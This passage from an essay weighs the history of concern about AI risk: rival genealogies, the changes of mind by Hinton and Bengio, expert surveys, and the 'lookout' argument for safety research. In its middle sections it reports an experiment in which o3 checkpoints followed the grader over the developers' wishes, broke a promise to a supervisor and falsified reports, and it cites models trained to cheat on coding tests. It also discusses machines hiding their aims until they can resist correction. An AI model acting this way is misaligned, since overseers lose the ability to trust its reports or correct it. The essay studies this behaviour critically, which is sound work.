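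Moynihan's history conflicts directly with Thelot's. He calls apocalypse and extinction "false friends", like the English "gift" and the German *Gift*, which means poison. God's justice prevails in an apocalypse, whereas after an extinction the universe continues with nobody in it to care about justice. Moynihan thinks people could take extinction seriously only when they stopped believing in the apocalypse, so he sees concern about extinction as a break with religion.

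He also thinks the change was an advance in knowledge. Older moral outlooks assumed that there would always be people to act morally, and he compares these outlooks to classical mechanics, which remains accurate within limits that a later theory revealed. In Williams's terms, he is claiming a history of discovery. On his account, people discovered that humanity could end, but his history does not show that AI is likely to end it.

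Moynihan regards the idea of human extinction as a great achievement of modern thought, and says that historians should try to change present priorities. He has worked with the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom founded. Torres, after years as a longtermist, also wrote a long history of Western thinking about extinction, *Human Extinction* (2023). Writing it left Torres more convinced than ever that the Western approach to the subject is impoverished. Torres thinks people should look elsewhere, including to Indigenous traditions.

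### Shared ancestors

The hostile and favourable histories share several ancestors, including Darwin. Butler applied Darwin's theory to machines in 1863, and Galton began to apply it to human breeding soon afterwards. Following Galton leads to Huxley and transhumanism, and following Butler leads to Turing.

The rival histories also have Good in common. In *Insidious Imaginaries*, a hostile survey of speculation about AI, Grba (2025) traces the idea of runaway AI from the mathematician John von Neumann, who considered and rejected it, to Good, and then to Ray Kurzweil, Hans Moravec and Vernor Vinge. These last three turned it into the vision of a "singularity", a point at which technological progress transforms human life beyond recognition. Vinge quoted Good's argument in the 1993 essay that made the word famous. Because singularitarians took up the same argument, Good can appear as a scientist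 who identified a danger or as a prophet of a machine paradise, and he was a little of both.

*TASRA* also lists Yudkowsky and Bostrom among those who examined the danger in this century. Both came out of the transhumanist circles that Gebru and Torres describe, so the favourable history overlaps with theirs. A historian can leave those circles out by stopping with Good in 1965, or leave out Turing and Wiener by starting with the Extropians in the 1990s.

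Wiener is the hardest of these figures to place in the TESCREAL history. He was not a transhumanist, and after the Second World War he publicly refused to help with research on guided missiles. In 1949 he wrote to the head of the American car workers' union to warn that automation would put its members out of work. Researchers who study how AI harms workers today could claim him as an ancestor as easily as those who fear losing control of AI.

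## Whether a history of concern about AI risk could support it

A history could support concern about AI risk by showing that sceptics came to share it for reasons they already accepted, which is Williams's test for progress. It could also show that the concern spread through a process sensitive to whether the danger is real, or that people need the practice of looking for such dangers. Showing only that distinguished people held the concern earlier would not make it more likely to be true. Nobody seems to have applied these three tests to AI risk before, so critics have not yet had a chance to correct the applications that follow.

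### Why Hinton and Bengio changed their minds

Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023, partly because of his age and partly because he had changed his mind about AI. "I have suddenly switched my views," he said in an interview quoted by Fortune (2023). As Brown reports in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, he had long thought that computer models were less powerful than the human brain. He now thought that models like GPT-4 were starting to show common sense, and that they held a thousand times as much knowledge as a person with far fewer connections than a brain. Copies of a model can also share whatever one of them learns, whereas a physicist can only teach quantum mechanics to other people slowly. Hinton worried that a machine able to set its own subgoals would soon find that gaining control helps with almost any goal.

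Yoshua Bengio gives a fuller account in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. He recalls reading a draft of a 2019 book by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who argued that machines with the wrong goals could escape human control. Bengio understood the argument but carried on as before, because he thought human-level AI was decades or centuries away. When ChatGPT came out, he looked for its failures and found some, but within a month or two he was more impressed than he had expected. GPT-4 was better still at reasoning, although its makers had probably changed little except the amount of computing power and data. He revised his estimate for human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years, with 90 per cent confidence.

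This part of Bengio's change of mind meets Williams's condition. Bengio had already accepted that the danger would matter if human-level AI were near, and had denied only that it was near. Throughout his career he had judged systems by what they can do, and by that standard the new models counted against his denial. Any colleague who had set the danger aside because human-level AI seemed distant now had the same reason to reconsider. In Queloz's terms, the change also looks like a small history of discovery, since the best explanation of why Bengio shortened his estimate includes the real abilities of the systems he tried.

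But Bengio took the part of the argument about machines escaping control from Russell and from the safety research he began to read in 2023, rather than from anything GPT-4 did. That research convinced him that nobody yet knows how to make an AI agent controllable. Someone who rejects Russell's argument can accept everything Bengio learned about the speed of progress and conclude only that useful machines will arrive sooner.

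Bengio gives a different kind of reason in a later talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, where he says he did not take the arguments seriously until he thought about the future of his children and grandchild. A hostile genealogist might say that he was frightened into his belief, but Bengio also describes the feelings that had kept him from it. A scientist who has built his identity on doing good finds it painful to think his work may be destructive, so he looks for reassurance. Love for a grandchild can lead him back to an argument he has been avoiding, though it doesn't make a catastrophe any more likely. Whether Bengio was right to be convinced therefore depends on the argument.

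### Researchers who remain unconvinced

Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, with Hinton and Bengio, but he has not joined them in their concern about AI risk. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Bengio mentions many debates with LeCun, whom he calls a friend. LeCun has argued publicly that language models lack the grasp of the physical world and the ability to plan that human-level intelligence requires, and that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate. Bengio gave up a different objection. Better exam results alone will not change the mind of someone who thinks language models are the wrong kind of machine.

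Many less famous researchers have other priorities. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) analysed 4,260 responses to a survey they ran in the summer of 2024. When asked what one thing about AI worried them most, only 3 per cent of respondents named existential risk and 4 per cent named alignment and control, compared with 11 per cent for malicious use and 9 per cent for misinformation. One respondent was worried about how people use much more "stupid" AI for their own benefit, not about a rogue superintelligence. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as a normal technology.

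The answers to that question don't support so strong a conclusion. A researcher might think there is a 5 per cent chance that AI will destroy humanity and still name misinformation, because she sees it every day. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues did ask for probabilities in their October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They worded the question about extinction, or something similarly bad, in four ways. The median answer was 5 per cent for three of the wordings and 10 per cent for the other, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey.

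Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in that survey. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of the survey's questions assumed the outlook of people who worry about existential risk. O'Donovan and colleagues add that a single number hides how uncertain researchers are. Grace and her colleagues looked for signs that some groups were more likely to respond than others, but this check could easily miss people who refused for Dietterich's reason.

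The newest expert survey is less open to this objection because it includes separate estimates of the danger for different speeds of progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports forecasts that a standing panel made between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The panel estimated the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe in which more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years. If progress is slow and AI remains a capable assistant, the median expert's estimate was 0.08 per cent by 2030 and 2 per cent by 2100. If AI can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical work by 2030, the figures rise to 1 per cent and 10 per cent.

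These answers suggest that many experts reason as Bengio did, and think the danger depends heavily on how soon powerful AI arrives. But the answers also cover people deliberately using AI to kill on that scale, so they don't measure the risk of losing control alone. Definitions matter even more in the University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026). Its 272 experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10 per cent likely to cause a catastrophe within five years if nobody acts to reduce them. But financial losses of more than 100 billion dollars counted as a catastrophe, and a cyberattack could cause those without any machine escaping control.

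### Friends, money and selection

None of these surveys followed sceptics over time and recorded why they changed their minds, so influences other than argument may explain much of the shift in opinion. Gebru, for example, points out that Hinton and Bengio knew people who were already worried. But Bengio also argued regularly with LeCun, and LeCun had once worked in Hinton's laboratory. Each man had friends on both sides, so friendship alone does not explain which side he chose.

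Money can also either suppress concern about AI risk or spread it. Hinton said he could not discuss AI safety freely while Google was paying him. His resignation is good evidence that he is sincere, though sincere people are often wrong. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil argue in *AI going rogue?* (2026) that wealthy technologists such as Elon Musk have brought attention, political power and investment to alarming claims about AI. If a rich backer pays for research into a danger, more people will study it and write about it whether or not the danger is real.

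Bareis and his colleagues also reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support. According to some of the papers, machines become dangerous when they become conscious. That argument is weak, but the concern does not depend on it, since Wiener's machine was dangerous without being conscious. The review covered only papers that focus on existential risk, which were presumably written by people who thought the subject was worth writing about. Selection probably works the other way in the companies that build AI, since someone convinced that the work endangers everybody is less likely to choose it as a career.

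The conversions are therefore modest evidence. If ChatGPT would have alarmed Hinton and Bengio just as much had their fears been groundless, their alarm is not evidence of danger, just as the rival's accusation was not evidence about the mayor. But they are unusually well placed to notice technical mistakes in an argument about neural networks, and they did not find one that reassured them. This counts for less because LeCun, who is equally well placed, thinks he has found several mistakes.

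### What early predictions got right and wrong

A future catastrophe cannot cause anyone's present belief in it, but a prediction can still depend on the truth. A doctor's prognosis does so when she bases it on a tumour that will later make the patient ill. One can check whether concern about AI has this kind of basis by looking at what people predicted about the machines.

Some of the best-known predictions about how fast AI would advance were too early. I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that someone would more probably than not build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, but nobody did. Vernor Vinge wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, and that period has not yet ended.

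More recent forecasters have tended to underestimate AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the predictions that 169 experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting events) made in a 2022 tournament with what happened. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The experts had given this a probability of 8.6 per cent, and the superforecasters 2.3 per cent. Across four measures of AI progress, the experts gave the actual results an average probability of 24.6 per cent, and the superforecasters 9.7 per cent.

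On the tournament's 38 questions with known answers, forecasters' accuracy had almost no correlation with their views about long-term risk. The questions covered energy and weapons as well as AI, and the experts were further off than the superforecasters about the price of green hydrogen. The tournament is good evidence that forecasters underestimated AI, but it gives no reason to trust one group's estimate of extinction over another's.

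Most warnings about AI concern machines more powerful than any that existed when the warnings were given, though critics sometimes treat the absence of a catastrophe as a failed prophecy. Suppose a worried person thinks there is a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe by 2030, which is the expert panel's figure for rapid progress, and a sceptic thinks there is none. If 2030 arrives safely, the odds that the worried person is right should fall by only 1 per cent. Those safe years give the sceptic almost no support, but a view that they can hardly weaken has to get its own support from somewhere else.

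Warnings about particular systems are easier to check. In February 2019, OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear that people would misuse it. It released the model that November, having seen no strong evidence of misuse. This was a false alarm, but it concerned misuse rather than a machine escaping control.

### Wiener's warning and an experiment on o3

Wiener warned about how machines would behave if they pursued a badly described goal, not about when such machines would arrive. Researchers can now test something close to his warning because developers train language models by reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores a model's attempts at a task and the training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

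Such a test is hard to design because a model that does what its developers want behaves the same as one that does whatever its grader rewards, as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, distinguished the two by changing what models had learned about their graders. Most of the team worked at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, and the rest at OpenAI.

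The researchers used a language model to write thousands of fictitious memos, articles and textbooks, and trained two copies of the same model on them. In one copy's documents, OpenAI's grader rewarded single quotation marks in computer code, while the company's leaders wanted double ones. In the other copy's documents, these preferences were reversed. If each copy wrote code in the style that the grader rewarded in its documents, the model was following the grader's preference over the leaders'. The researchers chose trivial matters of style so that neither answer would be better.

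They applied this method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a single training run that included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more strongly with the grader when it conflicted with the company's leaders, users or an invented European law. The results changed much less when the conflict was between two of these other parties, so the later versions had not simply become better at following whatever they had read in the documents.

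The team also tested honesty. A model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, and then needed the tool to finish its task. The late version of o3 broke the promise 87 per cent of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finished tasks and the leaders want honesty, and 9 per cent of the time if it had learned the reverse. For the early version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent. The swap therefore changed the odds of a broken promise by a factor of about 68 in the late version and about 2 in the early one. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports, produced a similar difference between the two versions.

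Højmark and colleagues tested their method on models they had trained to please a particular party. It usually identified the right party, but it had trouble with the model trained to please users. They also tried it on two models that the nonprofit Redwood Research had trained in a way that led them to cheat on coding tests. One shifted towards the grader's preferred style by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 before that training. The other shifted by 15 points, compared with 2 before.

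All the o3 results come from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks. They also depend on the assumption that the fictitious documents changed only what the model had learned about graders and leaders. These versions had received no safety training, so the 87 per cent figure does not describe the o3 that OpenAI sold to the public.

An argument from Wiener's warning to a catastrophe needs roughly these steps:

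1. Developers train machines on scores that only approximate what they want.
2. Some machines learn to pursue the score even when they have information that the developers want something else.
3. Developers fail to correct this before the machines are powerful enough to resist them.
4. The machines then do catastrophic harm.

The experiment is good evidence that training can produce machines that pursue the score against their developers' wishes. It also gives some reason to expect that this will be hard for developers to correct, because such a machine can behave well whenever someone is grading it. But the researchers did find the problem, in a machine that had no power to resist them. Breaking a promise about an editing tool is also far less serious than a catastrophe, and the results don't show whether anyone will build a machine that could resist its developers.

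A sceptic can also argue that developers should reward honesty, because the late version usually kept its promise when it had learned that the grader rewards it. That is sensible where a grader can tell whether the model was honest, but less helpful when the grader can be fooled or the model has learned that nobody is checking.

### What the history adds to the experiments

The experiment is direct evidence of how o3 behaves. Someone who has read about it learns nothing more about o3 from Wiener's worry in 1960 about war-gaming machines.

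Wiener deserves some credit for making his prediction so early, because he could not have adjusted his argument to fit the results. But people made many predictions about computers in 1960, and historians of AI risk naturally remember the ones that now look wise. Judging how impressive Wiener's success is would require a list of the warnings that proved wrong, and nobody seems to have compiled one.

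The history is more useful against the claim that concern about AI is only a sales pitch, because Wiener made the main argument for that concern long before today's AI companies existed. This removes one reason to distrust the concern, but settling whether AI is dangerous still takes arguments and experiments.

### The need for lookouts

People have made most technologies safer by trial and error. Engineers learned from early air crashes how to build better aeroplanes, and the crashes, though terrible, left enough people alive to apply the lessons. A society needs another way to find out about any mistakes that would leave nobody able to correct them. Bengio makes the same point when he says we cannot wait until irreversible damage is done before changing course.

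A pragmatic genealogy of AI safety research could begin with a community that depends on powerful tools. Such a community would have reason to ask some of its members to look for dangers in advance, and this practice could develop gradually from the ordinary testing of bridges and boilers. We depend on powerful tools too, so we have a similar reason to support people who do this work.

This argument supports the practice of looking out for catastrophe but doesn't show how probable one is. It holds only if the danger is more than negligible, and how much more depends on the costs. Suppose a fire lookout costs a town the price of one house each year, a great fire would destroy a thousand houses, and a warning would save half of them. The lookout is worth paying for if the chance of such a fire is more than 1 in 500 a year. The townspeople can therefore have good reason to employ him while believing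 that there will almost certainly be no fire this year.

Bengio illustrates the difference with a disagreement in 1939 between the physicists Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard. Fermi thought there was perhaps a 10 per cent chance of a nuclear chain reaction, and that the conservative course was to play this down. Szilard thought the conservative course was to assume that it would happen and take precautions. Fermi's caution suits a scientist deciding what to assert, while Szilard's suits someone deciding what to prepare for. Szilard looks better in hindsight because the chain reaction turned out to be possible. A 10 per cent chance would have been enough to make his attitude defensible even if it hadn't, but the same attitude would not be defensible towards every alarming idea a physicist might have.

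The need is weaker if AI is likely to fail in small ways before it fails in large ones. Some members of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expect this, and think smaller disasters would lead governments to impose protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity. The median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that by 2050 AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does 100 billion dollars of damage. People could learn a great deal from such an event. But if a machine hid its aims until it was powerful enough to resist correction, there might be no small disaster to learn from. The lookouts are trying to discover, among other things, whether machines would do this.

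False alarms also do harm. Bareis and colleagues report the complaint that fear of uncontrollable AI takes money, research and regulators' time away from present harms, such as the use of AI in policing vulnerable groups. O'Donovan and colleagues suggest that current talk about AI may alienate the public and discourage people from taking part in decisions. And a town that evacuates every week over false alarms will soon ignore its lookout. The amount of harm depends mostly on what people do after a warning. An experiment on o3 does little harm, while a long halt to AI research might delay new medicines, so it makes sense to demand much stronger evidence for a halt than for another experiment.

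Lookouts are useful only if they will also report that they have seen nothing. A lookout who is paid for every alarm will raise too many, and his neighbours will learn little from them. Researchers who depend on worried donors face a similar temptation, so they particularly need the virtues that Williams called Accuracy and Sincerity. Højmark and colleagues say plainly that the rise in siding with the grader was smaller and less certain on two of their main sets of tasks, which is a good sign. A field that never published such results would be much harder to defend by appeal to the need for lookouts.

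The need for lookouts is also not specific to loss of control. The experts in the University of Queensland survey prioritized cyberattacks, weapons, competitive pressure among developers and failures of governance. Peter Slattery, one of the researchers, said that the public and users suffer most of the harm from AI but have little power to reduce it, while companies and governments have limited incentives to slow down. The public therefore has the most reason to employ lookouts, and a company racing its competitors may prefer that they look elsewhere.

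### Companies that warn and build

Some of the most prominent warnings come from companies building the systems they warn about. Kayser-Bril finds this suspicious and notes that even the nuclear industry always played down the risk of disasters at its reactors. He thinks AI executives talk about future dangers partly so they can argue that only they can control their creations.

Williams's test for acceptance produced by power applies to this last claim. Suppose people agree that a few companies should develop powerful AI under rules those companies wrote, and they agree because the same companies told them that AI is too dangerous for anyone else. Their agreement gives the companies no authority, just as the tenants' agreement gave none to the landowners who ran the school. The companies would need other support for their position, such as a safety record that outsiders had examined.

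The claim that AI is dangerous has a better chance of passing, because much of its support comes from outside the companies. Wiener had no stake in them, Bengio is a university professor, and Hinton gave up his job at Google before he spoke out. Outsiders who doubt a company's account can also check some of the experimental evidence themselves. They cannot repeat the tests on unfinished versions of o3 unless OpenAI gives them access, but anyone with enough computing power can download the original versions of the two models that Redwood Research trained to cheat and repeat that training.

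A company's admissions are also more believable when they are unlikely to attract customers. A report that its model breaks promises to get a better score is one example, whereas a warning that its next model may be powerful enough to end civilisation could also serve as an advertisement. Warnings also don't always protect a company from regulation. On 12 June 2026, the American government ordered the suspension of foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. Some of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel had already taken Anthropic's decision to withhold an earlier model as a sign that governments would soon step in.

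The same test applies to reassurance. If advertising by companies with products to sell convinced the public that AI is harmless, that confidence would be no better founded than fear produced in the same way. In either case, outsiders need access to the models and permission to publish what they find.
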